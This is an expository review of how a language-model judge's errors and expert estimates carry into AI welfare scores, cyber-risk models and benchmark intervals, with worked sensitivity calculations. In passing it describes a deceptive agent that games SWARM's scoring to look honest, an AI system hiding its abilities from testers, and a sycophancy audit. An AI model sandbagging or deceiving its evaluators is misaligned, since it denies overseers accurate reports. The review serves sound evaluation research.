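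The predicted behaviour can change just as abruptly. With the correct payoffs, each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does. If the evaluator understates the payoff from mutual release by 0.9, both companies still release, and the predicted total is 0.2. If the error is 1.1, a company that expects its rival to release does better by delaying. The game is then Chicken, and if one company delays while the other releases, the predicted total rises to 5. The forecast is much better because the evaluator scored mutual release, the worst outcome, slightly lower.

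The adviser's score no longer jumps if it measures how much welfare a choice gives up instead of whether the choice was best. With the error of 0.6, recommending that both companies delay gives up only 0.2 out of 5 in welfare.

### Payoffs written by a language model

GT-HARMBENCH scores models on whether they choose the outcome with the highest total payoff. The 15 models tested chose it in 61 per cent of cases on average. GPT-5.1 wrote the payoffs as whole numbers from −10 to 10. Cobben and colleagues therefore checked whether the best outcome depends on the exact numbers or only on their order.

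In Stag Hunt, Battle of the Sexes, Coordination and No Conflict, the order of the payoffs is enough to show that a coordinated outcome gives the highest total payoff, because at least one coordinated outcome is better for both players than any failure to coordinate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, mutual cooperation gives the highest total only if twice the cooperative payoff exceeds the sum of the payoffs when one player takes advantage of the other. All 490 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios meet this condition, with a margin that averages 56 per cent of the scenario's payoff range and is never below 14 per cent. The condition holds less often in Chicken, where mutual cooperation is the only best outcome in 61 per cent of scenarios and ties with a one-sided outcome in another 33 per cent.

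Cobben and colleagues then redrew every scenario's payoffs 1,000 times, keeping their rank order. The best outcome changed in 67 per cent of the draws for Chicken and never in the other games. The models' scores fell by 8 points on average, or about 32 points on the Chicken scenarios alone. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99 and no model moving more than two places. A payoff error of this kind therefore affects a claim such as "models choose well 61 per cent of the time" much more than it affects a comparison between models.

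The Prisoner's Dilemma result is weaker than it sounds, because the redraws also preserved the condition that makes mutual cooperation best. If the redraws had kept only the order of the payoffs and spread their values uniformly, the best outcome would have changed in a quarter of draws. The same assumption predicts the 67 per cent for Chicken, because any change breaks the ties and about half of the other scenarios switch. The wide margins in the original payoffs are better evidence that the Prisoner's Dilemma results are robust, provided that GPT-5.1's numbers are roughly right.

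None of this tests whether GPT-5.1 put the payoffs in the right order. The same model wrote the scenarios and then judged whether each was realistic and matched its intended game, so the filter would not catch a misunderstanding common to both steps. Two people agreed on the type of game for 26 of 30 scenarios, which is reassuring about the stories, but they did not see the payoffs.

The average also depends on the mix of games. The 61 per cent figure weights each game by its number of scenarios, which ranges from 28 for No Conflict to 490 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Weighting the six games equally raises the average to 68 per cent and moves Gemini 3 Flash from 9 points behind Llama 3.2 3B to slightly ahead. Neither weighting reflects how often such situations arise in practice.

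*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why an average over test items can understate the errors users encounter. We can picture a model's knowledge as a row of points with gaps between them, where answers are less reliable in longer gaps. If half the gaps are 2 units long and half are 8, the average gap is 5. But 80 per cent of tasks fall in the long gaps, so the average task falls in a gap of 6.8. An evaluator who calculated payoffs from the average gap would be too optimistic.

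### A model that estimates its own payoffs

In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write a payoff table before it answers a question. The table estimates what the user and the model would each gain from every combination of the user's next question (vague or detailed) and the model's response (a direct answer, a request for clarification, or an answer with a question added). The model then picks the combination with the highest geometric mean of the two payoffs.

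These payoffs are not measured, and nothing compares them with what users actually gain. During training, a judge checks whether the model solved its own table correctly, and a rule forbids giving both sides the same payoff in a cell, because the model had started doing so everywhere. A provider can also edit the table before the model answers. In one example, adding a penalty for the cost of text changed the response from a clarifying question to a direct answer.

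The training reward uses a separate calculation. User welfare U is 50 per cent answer quality, 20 per cent suitable length and 30 per cent short reasoning. The model's own "welfare" L is 40 per cent answer quality, 20 per cent suitable length, 20 per cent correct format and 20 per cent quality of the payoff table. Social welfare is √(UL). A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judges answer quality on most tasks, so its errors affect both U and L.

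On the safety prompts, U was 0.62 and L was 0.82. Overrating answer quality by 0.1 would raise social welfare by about 0.046. GTAlign led the next best method by 0.032, so the judge could have created the whole lead by overrating GTAlign's answers by 0.07 more than the other method's.

The ranking also depends on counting the model's welfare as well as the user's. A version trained only on user welfare did better for users on three of the four test sets, though narrowly on one. On the safety prompts it scored 0.75 for user welfare, against GTAlign's 0.62, even though it offered a safe alternative to only 64 per cent of harmful requests, compared with GTAlign's 98 per cent. Its score was presumably higher because half of the user welfare measure rewards length and short reasoning. A more accurate judge would not fix this, so an evaluator who wanted safety to take priority would have to change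 the formula.

The paper calls its weights part of a "stable performance plateau". The evidence is a test that changed each weight by 0.1 and measured how often the resulting answers matched or beat the best available trade-offs between U and L. The results ranged from 52 to 59 per cent. But two settings of the user weights appear twice in the table with different results, 59.0 and 56.9 per cent for one and 55.8 and 58.7 for the other. Because of these unexplained differences of up to 3 points, the test could detect only large effects, such as the one it found when the weight on answer quality fell to 0.4.

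Human ratings offer some support for the measure. In a small study with three annotators, satisfaction correlated with social welfare at 0.77. But the study compared GTAlign with two weaker versions of the same model, not with the versions trained on other welfare formulas, so it cannot show that √(UL) is the right way to combine U and L.

### When an auditor's gain is also the community's

Even with accurate payoffs, an auditor may weigh different kinds of harm differently from the people affected. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models this problem with a community that chooses between two AI agents. One seeks approval, and the other audits each request for harm from greed, ego, aggression and deceit. The second agent picks the action with the lowest weighted harm, so by the auditor's weights it never does worse than refusing or doing exactly as asked.

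Treat the auditor's weights, the community's weights and the average reduction in each kind of harm as three arrows. A gain for the auditor is certain to be a gain for the community as well if:

angle between the two sets of weights + angle between the auditor's weights and the reduction in harm ≤ 90°

Suppose the community cares equally about deceit and greed, while the auditor counts only deceit, so their weights are 45° apart. If the agent reduces harm from deceit by 1 but increases harm from greed by 0.5, the second angle is 27°. The sum is below 90°, so the condition holds, and the community gains 0.5. If harm from greed increases by 1.5 instead, the second angle is 56° and the sum exceeds 90°. The auditor still records a gain of 1, but the community loses 0.5.

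The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If harm from greed had fallen by 1.5, the angles would be the same and the community would gain 2.5. With three or more kinds of harm, the result can also depend on the units, because rescaling one kind changes the angles without changing whether the community gains. If the community's weights and the reductions in harm are both known, multiplying them and adding up the results is simpler. The angles are more useful when the disagreement is known only roughly.

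In SWARM, the angle between the default weights and equal weights is 19°, and the set with the most weight on task progress is 52° from equal weights. An auditor who used the task-progress set for a community that wanted equal weights could be sure of a shared gain only if the improvement lay within 38° of the auditor's weights.

The loss can build up when the agent modifies a request over several rounds, because each round can pass the audit and still leave the community slightly worse off. Lewis-Sandy's approximate upper limit on the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The model also assumes that the auditor measures each kind of harm correctly. A judge that overlooks harm from greed would have the same effect as an auditor who gives it no weight, even if the auditor's official weights matched the community's.

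### The missing link to the judge

No one appears to have published a global sensitivity analysis that traces a judge's errors through to a welfare figure. Aiersilan and Savitt come closest, but in their test of the scoring stage they change the weights and leave the signals free of error. The SWARM project has run many more experiments than the paper describes, so an unpublished analysis may exist.

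SWARM would also need a structural change to measure the damage done by a judge's errors, because it computes all its payoffs and safety measures from p and keeps no separate record of whether an interaction truly went well. For example, a deceptive agent that makes no progress on the task but avoids rework and rejections and raises engagement by 0.8 gets a composite score of 0.56 and a p of 0.75, slightly above the average honest agent's. SWARM records a surplus of 1.26 for the interaction. If the interaction was harmful, the two agents lost 1 and outsiders lost 2, but neither loss appears in the results.

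One companion experiment may contain a real example of judge bias. Claude models instructed to be safe scored slightly worse on toxicity than others, and Aiersilan and Savitt attribute this to a scoring program that wrongly counted cautious language as uncooperative. None of the experiment's 19 statistical comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests, so the difference may be noise.

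A better design would first draw the true outcome of each interaction, then generate the judge's score from chosen error rates, and compare reported welfare with actual welfare. This would probably take little computing power, since Aiersilan and Savitt ran their main experiments on a laptop. With fixed agents and no governance, the program could recompute welfare from its stored logs. But if a circuit breaker or an acceptance rule uses the scores, each change to the judge's errors requires a new run, because it changes which interactions take place.

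Such a study would show how far a judge's error propagates under given assumptions, but it could not supply those assumptions, and neither could running more seeds. Aiersilan and Savitt report an effect size of 11.3 for the simulation with adaptive agents, which is enormous by the standards of experiments on people. This effect size divides a change by the variation between runs, and every run uses the same payoffs, so it cannot show whether a harmful interaction really does twice as much damage to outsiders as to the agents involved. That ratio has to come from outside the simulation, usually from expert opinion when there are no records of past harm.

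## Risk models built on expert estimates

A risk model multiplies how often people attempt something harmful by how often they succeed and by how much damage each success does. Two companion papers from December 2025 use expert opinion to connect these quantities to an AI system's benchmark scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyber attacks.

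### From a benchmark score to annual damage

The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations. The cybersecurity paper models nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state, so their combined risk is not an estimate of all cyber risk.

For each scenario, the modellers calculate a baseline, which is the annual damage if attackers had no useful AI:

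annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The baseline figures come from incident reports, statistics and case studies, and an expert reviews each scenario. Attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often conceal their losses, so even the baseline is uncertain.

Experts then estimated how AI would change each factor, using tasks from two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 competition puzzles in computer security, and BountyBench uses real software flaws. Murray and colleagues ruled out benchmarks that need a language model as judge, so that a given score would always mean the same thing. They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked the experts what value a factor would have if this were the hardest task an AI system could reliably solve. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest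 and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in between. They then discussed their answers and revised them. The revised answers form a table that converts a benchmark score into a probability or a quantity.

A Bayesian network, a map of how the quantities depend on one another, combines the answers. Experts estimate the probability of each step in an attack assuming the previous step succeeded. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the network multiplies these probabilities. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for every factor from distributions fitted to the experts' answers and calculates the damage, repeating this many times to produce a distribution of annual damage.

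Each run takes all its values from one expert. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one expert gives each step a 50 per cent chance of success while another gives each 80 per cent. The attack's overall chance of success is 3 per cent using the first expert's estimates and 33 per cent using the second's, for an average of 18 per cent. If the program chose an expert at random for each step, the average would be only 12 per cent, because the calculation would leave out the correlation between an expert's estimates for different steps.

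Risk models that avoid language-model judges still contain measurement error. If a benchmark places an AI system one task too high, every factor that depends on the score shifts. An error that raised each of ten factors by 10 per cent would multiply the expected damage by 2.6. Testers can also underestimate a system, either because they fail to bring out its full ability or because the system hides it. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues write that this possibility "would dominate any other parameter" if the model included it. The current models leave it out, so no analysis of their uncertainty can account for it.

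### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to supply 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate estimates for the other eight. The model simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

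Human experts and a language model both estimated the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 per cent away, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If three quantities are each 54 per cent too low, their product is about a tenth of what it should be. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

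With the AI systems of October 2025, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two it fell, partly because of the shape of the distributions. For quantities, the method calculates the mean from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 10 attempts a year, with a range of 5 to 100 and a mean of 24. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 12 but gives a range of 8 to 18, the mean falls by half, to 12. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, although its output also included the argument that unreliable AI tools would slow some attackers down.

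### Which factors contribute most to the uncertainty

No single factor stood out. Murray and colleagues measured each factor's contribution with Borgonovo's delta index, which compares the distribution of total risk before and after learning the factor's value:

δᵢ = ½ × average over xᵢ of ∫ |f(y) − f(y | xᵢ)| dy

Here f(y) is the probability density of total risk, and f(y | xᵢ) is its density once factor i is known. The index is 0 if total risk is independent of the factor and approaches 1 if the factor determines it. The index is the same whether damage is measured in dollars or as the logarithm of dollars, so a few extreme values cannot dominate it as they can a variance.

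The researchers calculated the index for all four factors in all nine scenarios, at three levels of AI capability. They found that no single factor was enough to explain the total, and concluded from this that the factors contribute similarly. That conclusion does not follow, because one factor could matter several times as much as another and still leave much of the total unexplained.

The method itself tends to make the factors' contributions look similar. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so knowing one factor's value gives some information about which expert supplied it, and therefore about the other factors. The index includes that information in the factor's contribution.

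The choice of distribution also limits how much the damage per success can contribute. The distribution behind the formula for the mean has a variance of (mean − a)(b − mean)/7. If the quantity cannot be negative, its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) cannot exceed √(5/7), or about 0.85. An expert who thinks the damage is probably modest but could be enormous cannot express this. Disagreement between experts can widen the combined distribution, but in eight of the scenarios five versions of one language model take the place of the experts.

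A panel of simulated experts built on one language model probably shows too little disagreement, because it misses the larger differences between models. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put questions about a ransomware scenario to panels of simulated experts. In the first round, different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After the personas saw a summary of one another's answers, the first difference fell to 0.5 points and the second to 4.4. An evaluator could instead make the choice of estimator an uncertain input to the risk model. Human and simulated experts can differ more than tenfold on the increase in risk in the ransomware scenario, so that choice might well contribute more uncertainty than any other input.

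Murray and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide up the increase in expected damage. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio by which it increased. If AI raised the number of attackers by half and doubled the probability of success, the shares would be 37 and 63 per cent. No factor had the largest share in every scenario, and attempts per attacker never did. These shares do not show which estimate most needs improving, because a factor can cause most of the increase even when its value is known almost exactly.

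### From a failure rate to harm in use

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, start from a judged failure rate. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, which ignore how common and how serious each failure would be in use. Their first correction is for how common each kind of request is:

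harmful answers per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and query shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Harmful answers per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
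| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The figures here follow the paper's appendix because its main table swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content. The failure rates differ ninefold, but the estimated exposures differ a thousandfold.

Each category's share of queries also multiplies the judge's errors. An error of one percentage point in the refusal rate changes the estimate by 59 harmful answers per 100,000 queries for sexual content and by 0.5 for self-harm. That 0.5 is nearly half the self-harm estimate, but it barely changes the total across categories.

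The calculation assumes that the system refuses ordinary users as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, and it counts every harmful answer equally. A second example, about copyright, adds the size of the harm:

annual liability = failure rate × share of relevant queries × chance of legal action × queries per year × loss per case

Yu and colleagues multiply 3.65 million queries by a query share of 1 per cent, a failure rate of 0.6 per cent, a 0.2 per cent chance of legal action and a loss of $31,591. The product is about $14,000, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. The query share is the share of queries that are jailbreak attempts of any kind, because no figure exists for the share that try to extract copyrighted text.

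### The uncertainty in a product

When independent factors multiply, there are exact formulas for the two sensitivity indices. If factor i has a coefficient of variation cᵢ:

first-order index = cᵢ² / D

total-effect index = cᵢ² × ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (1 + cⱼ²) / D

D = ∏ⱼ (1 + cⱼ²) − 1

D is the variance of the product divided by the square of its mean. Each factor's mean square is (1 + c²) times the square of its mean, and the mean square of a product of independent factors is the product of their mean squares.

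Suppose a risk has three factors: a judge-measured success rate, the number of attempts and the harm per success. With the coefficients of variation below, D is 1.09 × 1.25 × 5 − 1, or 5.81.

| Factor | Coefficient of variation | First-order index | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged success rate | 0.3 | 1.5% | 10% |
| Attempts | 0.5 | 4.3% | 23% |
| Harm per success | 2.0 | 69% | 94% |

Learning the true success rate would reduce the variance of the total by only 1.5 per cent on average, and its standard deviation by less than 1 per cent. An evaluator who wants a better estimate of total risk should therefore study the harm first. This result depends on how uncertain the harm is. With the 0.85 limit that the cybersecurity models place on a single expert's answer, the average reduction in variance (the judge's first-order index) would be 6.7 per cent.

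Correlation between factors changes the mean of their product as well as its variance. If two factors have correlation r, their expected product is 1 + r·c₁·c₂ times the product of their means, where c₁ and c₂ are their coefficients of variation. If attempts and harm had a correlation of 0.5 in this example, the expected risk would be 50 per cent higher. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified". The cybersecurity models capture part of the dependence, because the same benchmark scores inform many factors, but they leave out the possibility that a higher chance of success attracts more attackers.

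### Comparing two AI systems

The judge becomes far more important when an evaluator compares two systems. If the number of attempts N and the harm per success H are the same for both, they cancel:

risk of A / risk of B = (p_A × N × H) / (p_B × N × H) = p_A / p_B

The ratio depends only on the judged success rates, p_A and p_B, so all its uncertainty comes from them, and research on harm cannot reduce it. Judge error that accounts for 1.5 per cent of the variance in total risk therefore accounts for all of the variance in the ratio. Suppose A's measured rate is 1.5 times B's, and each rate has an independent, lognormal error with a coefficient of variation of 0.3. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio then runs from about 0.7 to 3.4, so the evaluator cannot tell which system is riskier.

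The size of the difference between the two risks, (p_A − p_B) × N × H, depends on all three factors, but its sign depends only on p_A and p_B, which come from the judge. An error that inflates both success rates by the same percentage cancels in their ratio, but false alarms, as shown earlier, pull the ratio towards 1.

Attempts and harm do not always cancel out. In the models of Murray and colleagues, AI can change all four factors, so a more capable system might also attract more attackers. Use differs in an example from Yu and colleagues, who tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5 per cent of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts, but the estimated monthly burden of harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6-sol. This was mainly because the researchers assumed a 59 per cent share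 of use for ChatGPT and 3 per cent for Claude. A health agency needs the burden estimate to decide where to intervene, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the failure rates. Those rates came from a language-model judge that agreed exactly with an expert on 77 per cent of 30 responses.

### What experts can and cannot supply

Experts can contribute knowledge that no dataset contains, such as how often a small company overlooks a security alert, but they have much less to draw on when an event has never happened. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident data, whereas experts on biological weapons must reason about attacks that have not occurred. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which proposes a different Bayesian network, treats experts' answers as plausible ranges, not as calibrated frequencies.

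Experts on a panel can share a mistake, just as judges can. One of the ransomware questions concerned the amount a victim pays when it does pay. The briefing gave an average payment of $550,000 and a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays. Lorenz and Fritz found that four of the five simulated experts in each of two panels, one based on GPT-5.1 and the other on Claude Opus 4.1, started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median. They could trace the mistake because they had human answers for comparison and the language models' written reasoning. If the wording had misled the human experts too, the human and simulated panels would have agreed and the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

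Agreement with human experts is also a weak test, because human panels disagree. In an earlier study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, two human panels' estimates of the same probabilities differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by only 5.0 points.

Lorenz and Fritz also asked simulated experts to predict AI agents' scores on security benchmarks, where the true scores were known. The two leading language models were wrong by about 5 percentage points on average. But across the benchmarks, the experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases. A Monte Carlo simulation that treated such ranges as near-certain bounds would understate the uncertainty.

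On one benchmark, the largest errors came when an agent had outperformed every agent in the briefing. A risk model faces a similar problem when AI systems improve beyond the tasks its experts considered. The table assigns the same risk to every system that can solve the hardest of the five tasks, however much better one is than another. The cybersecurity models' "state of the art" setting describes October 2025, when the best result on BountyBench was 12.5 per cent, rather than the present. A harder benchmark would extend the scale, but the experts would have to provide new estimates.

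### Heavy-tailed harm

Copyright damages are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme awards make up much of their average. Yu and colleagues use a loss of $31,591, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale and converted back to dollars. That figure is close to the typical award, but an expected loss requires the ordinary mean. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with the spread they report, the ordinary mean is about 13 times larger, and the annual liability rises from $14,000 to about $180,000. About 60 per cent of that expected loss comes from the 2.3 per cent of cases with awards above $2.9 million.

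More data help only slowly. Even with the researchers' 202 awards, the standard error of the mean would be about 90 per cent of the mean on the same assumption. If the tails are heavier still, the variance can be infinite, which makes variance-based indices undefined. A program would still print values for these indices, but the values would change whenever a new extreme value appeared in the sample.

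An analyst can avoid this by dividing up the variance of the logarithm of risk, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and removes the interactions. If the three factors in the earlier example are lognormal, the judge accounts for 4 per cent of that variance, attempts for 12 per cent and harm for 84 per cent. This method shows which factor adds the most uncertainty about the order of magnitude of the risk, but it gives little weight to the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

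The probability of exceeding a chosen loss is often easier to use than an expected loss, and Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer it. The copyright example implies 0.44 cases a year, so about two years in three would have no loss. The chance of an award above $2.9 million would be about 1 per cent a year.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate heavy-tailed risks because they ask experts about the average outcome instead of the full range. They recommend modelling extreme events separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts for probabilities across severity levels from negligible to catastrophic. This makes experts state how likely they think a catastrophe is, but it gives them no new evidence about that likelihood.

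### The modellers' replies

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They publish the figures so that critics can say which estimate is wrong and by how much, which is hard to do when a risk is only described as "significant". They also hope to register predictions before experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI. These experiments could test some of the estimated success probabilities, but not the estimates of the number of attackers or the damage from a state's attack.

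The modellers also tested their review process by falsifying three of the twelve baseline probabilities in one scenario and warning the expert reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three, but not always strongly. They had raised one estimate from 50 to 85 per cent, and the reviewer called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60. The test also involved only one reviewer, and the warning made the false values easier to catch.

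Jackson and colleagues suggest using sensitivity analysis as an internal check, to find the factors whose errors matter least. They also argue that models with very different totals may still rank the same safeguard first. This follows from the product formula when both safeguards reduce the chance of success, because the uncertain harm then cancels out of the comparison. It does not cancel if one safeguard prevents many small attacks and the other limits the damage from a few very large ones.

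Workshop participants also described many current models as lower bounds, because they cover only some scenarios. A lower bound can show that a risk exceeds a limit, but not that the risk is below that limit. These models are lower bounds only if the estimates for the scenarios they cover are not too high.

Some critics object to the whole approach because AI accidents often arise from interactions between people and systems rather than from random component failures. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers treat such estimates as approximate and use them to compare orders of magnitude. This is a fair defence of rough estimates, but engineers in those industries can check many of their inputs against long records of equipment failures. The cybersecurity models instead depend on expert judgement for every effect of AI, and in eight of the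 nine scenarios a language model supplied that judgement.

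## How to report the uncertainty

A rough estimate is useful only if readers can see what it depends on. For a figure that starts from a judge's scores, they need to know:

1. what quantity the figure estimates
2. how often the judge is wrong, and on which outputs the evaluator measured this
3. how far the correction for any known bias moved the result
4. what range the evaluator gave each uncertain input, and on what basis
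5. how much of the variance comes from each stage, both alone and with its interactions
6. how the result changes under each value choice that people dispute

Current practice falls short of this. CoRIx is a composite index from ARIA, NIST's pilot evaluation of AI systems. NIST lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the improvements it still has to make.

### The quantity and the judge's errors

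Suppose a model always gets the same 140 of a benchmark's 200 questions right. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 70 per cent. If the 200 questions represent a larger set that the evaluator could have asked, its accuracy on the larger set is 70 per cent, give or take 6 points. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), call these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, shows that the usual calculation gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

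Keller and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. This model narrows the intervals but requires more assumptions, which they want evaluators to disclose. All three benchmarks have reference answers, so the demonstration does not address errors made by a judge.

A report should give the judge's error counts as well as percentages, because calibration sets are often small. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, compared its judge's ratings with human ratings of 73 responses. The judge missed 3 of the 9 sycophantic responses and raised no false alarms on the other 64. The miss rate is 33 per cent, but with only nine cases the 95 per cent interval runs from 7 to 70 per cent. The false alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6 per cent. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our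 Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports similar uncertainty about its own scoring. A second model agreed with the scoring on all 40 items checked, but the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. The scorer and the checker were both language models, so they could share errors that the check would miss.

### Carrying the judge's errors into the interval

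Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) set a good example in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. To measure how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism, they had GPT-5.4 decide whether the criticisms matched in each of 65,704 pairs, covering 82 papers. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 matching pairs and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs.

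To get an interval, they repeated three steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the share of pairs that the judge calls matching.
2. Draw a new true positive rate, as if retesting the judge on 70 matching pairs, and a new true negative rate, as if retesting it on 94 others.
3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen correction with those rates.

The interval is the middle 95 per cent of the results. Among pairs with one criticism from a person and one from an AI reviewer, the judge labelled 7.5 per cent as matching. The corrected figure is 5.1 per cent, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.0 per cent.

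Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the judge's true negative rate, which was estimated from 94 pairs with three false alarms. That uncertainty alone would give an interval of about 4 points either side of the estimate. One more false alarm would have lowered the estimate to 3.9 per cent, and one fewer would have raised it to 6.3 per cent.

Kim and colleagues print the raw and corrected rates side by side. They acknowledge that their calibration set contains no pairs of two human criticisms, so the correction for that group, from 6.0 to 3.4 per cent, assumes that the judge's error rates apply to those pairs too. The mix of pairs also affects the correction. Hard cases, in which both criticisms concerned the same part of the paper, made up 29 per cent of the non-matching pairs in the calibration set, but about 16 per cent of the non-matching pairs of human and AI criticisms in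 the full data. If the hard cases produced all three false alarms in the calibration set, the corrected rate for pairs of human and AI criticisms should be 6.8 per cent instead of 5.1.

The recipe would fail for a judge that made no mistakes on the calibration set, because step 2 would then draw an error rate of zero every time. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one correct and one incorrect label to each calibration count before they calculate the interval.

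They also estimate how many labels an evaluator needs. In their example, the judge accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers, 90 per cent of right ones, and 30 per cent of all answers in a very large test. They say an interval narrower than 0.1 needs about 200 labels, which by their formula means roughly 200 for right answers and 200 for wrong ones. This case is easy because the judge would accept 30 per cent even if every answer were wrong, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the interval can extend only upwards. If the judge accepted half the answers in the test, the formula would require about 440 labels of each kind.

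### Where the ranges come from

The ranges for the other inputs need the same scrutiny. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, propose a wider check called sensitivity auditing, for models that inform public decisions. It has seven rules:

1. Watch for mathematics that serves to impress or confuse.
2. Hunt for hidden assumptions.
3. Check whether the modellers have understated the uncertainty in the inputs to make the output look precise.
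4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Publish enough for others to reproduce the result.
6. Make sure the model addresses the right question.
7. Analyse the whole chain of reasoning at once, with a focus on the main conclusion.

In one of their cases, a Dutch public health institute estimated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year in the Netherlands. A later review found 35 assumptions behind the figure, and the most influential tended to have the weakest support. The most important was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. Experts at a workshop thought the most problematic assumptions were in numbers that the institute had taken from other disciplines and used in its model. A judge's score can bring hidden assumptions into a welfare model in the same way.

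The safety model for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in the United States used a range of 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year for the rate at which water seeps through the rock. Traces of chlorine from atomic bomb tests later suggested a rate of about 3 metres a year. A report should therefore give the basis for each input's range next to the input's total effect, so that readers can see which inputs have a large effect and a weak basis.

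The third rule also covers spurious precision. The results of the eight-run example vary so widely that a report should give their mean as 0.2, not 0.203.

### Averaging facts but not values

An uncertain fact has a true value that evidence could reveal. Averaging the result over the possible values gives the expected outcome, which is usually what someone needs to choose between two actions.

A value choice has no true value of that kind. If the outsiders in the eight-run example count as a third party, mean welfare is 0.20 when defined as the sum of payoffs and −0.72 when defined as the lowest payoff. The equally weighted average of the two is −0.26, which does not estimate welfare under either definition. The average becomes positive if the sum gets more than 78 per cent of the weight. Choosing the weights is therefore a further value judgement, and a reader who sees only the average cannot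 tell that it was made.

Saltelli and colleagues advise against running a separate sensitivity analysis for each scenario, because separate analyses can miss interactions. An evaluator can follow that advice and still show value choices side by side if one design includes them all and the results are reported for each. The size of a harm depends on both a fact, the amount of damage, and a value choice, the weight given to that damage. The evaluator should therefore average over the possible amounts of damage and report separate results for each weight.

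### Four ways to state the result

The harm judge from earlier flags 11.6 per cent of 1,000 outputs when the true harm rate is 2 per cent. In this example, the limit is 5 per cent.

If the judge correctly labelled 90 per cent of 500 harmless calibration outputs and 90 per cent of 100 harmful ones, a 95 per cent confidence interval corrected for the judge's errors runs from 0 to about 6 per cent, so the system may well meet the limit. The conventional interval for the flag rate ignores those errors and runs from 9.6 to 13.6 per cent, which would suggest a clear failure. A confidence interval is misleading when its formula leaves out a source of error, or when the judge's error rates were measured on a different kind of output from the one being evaluated.

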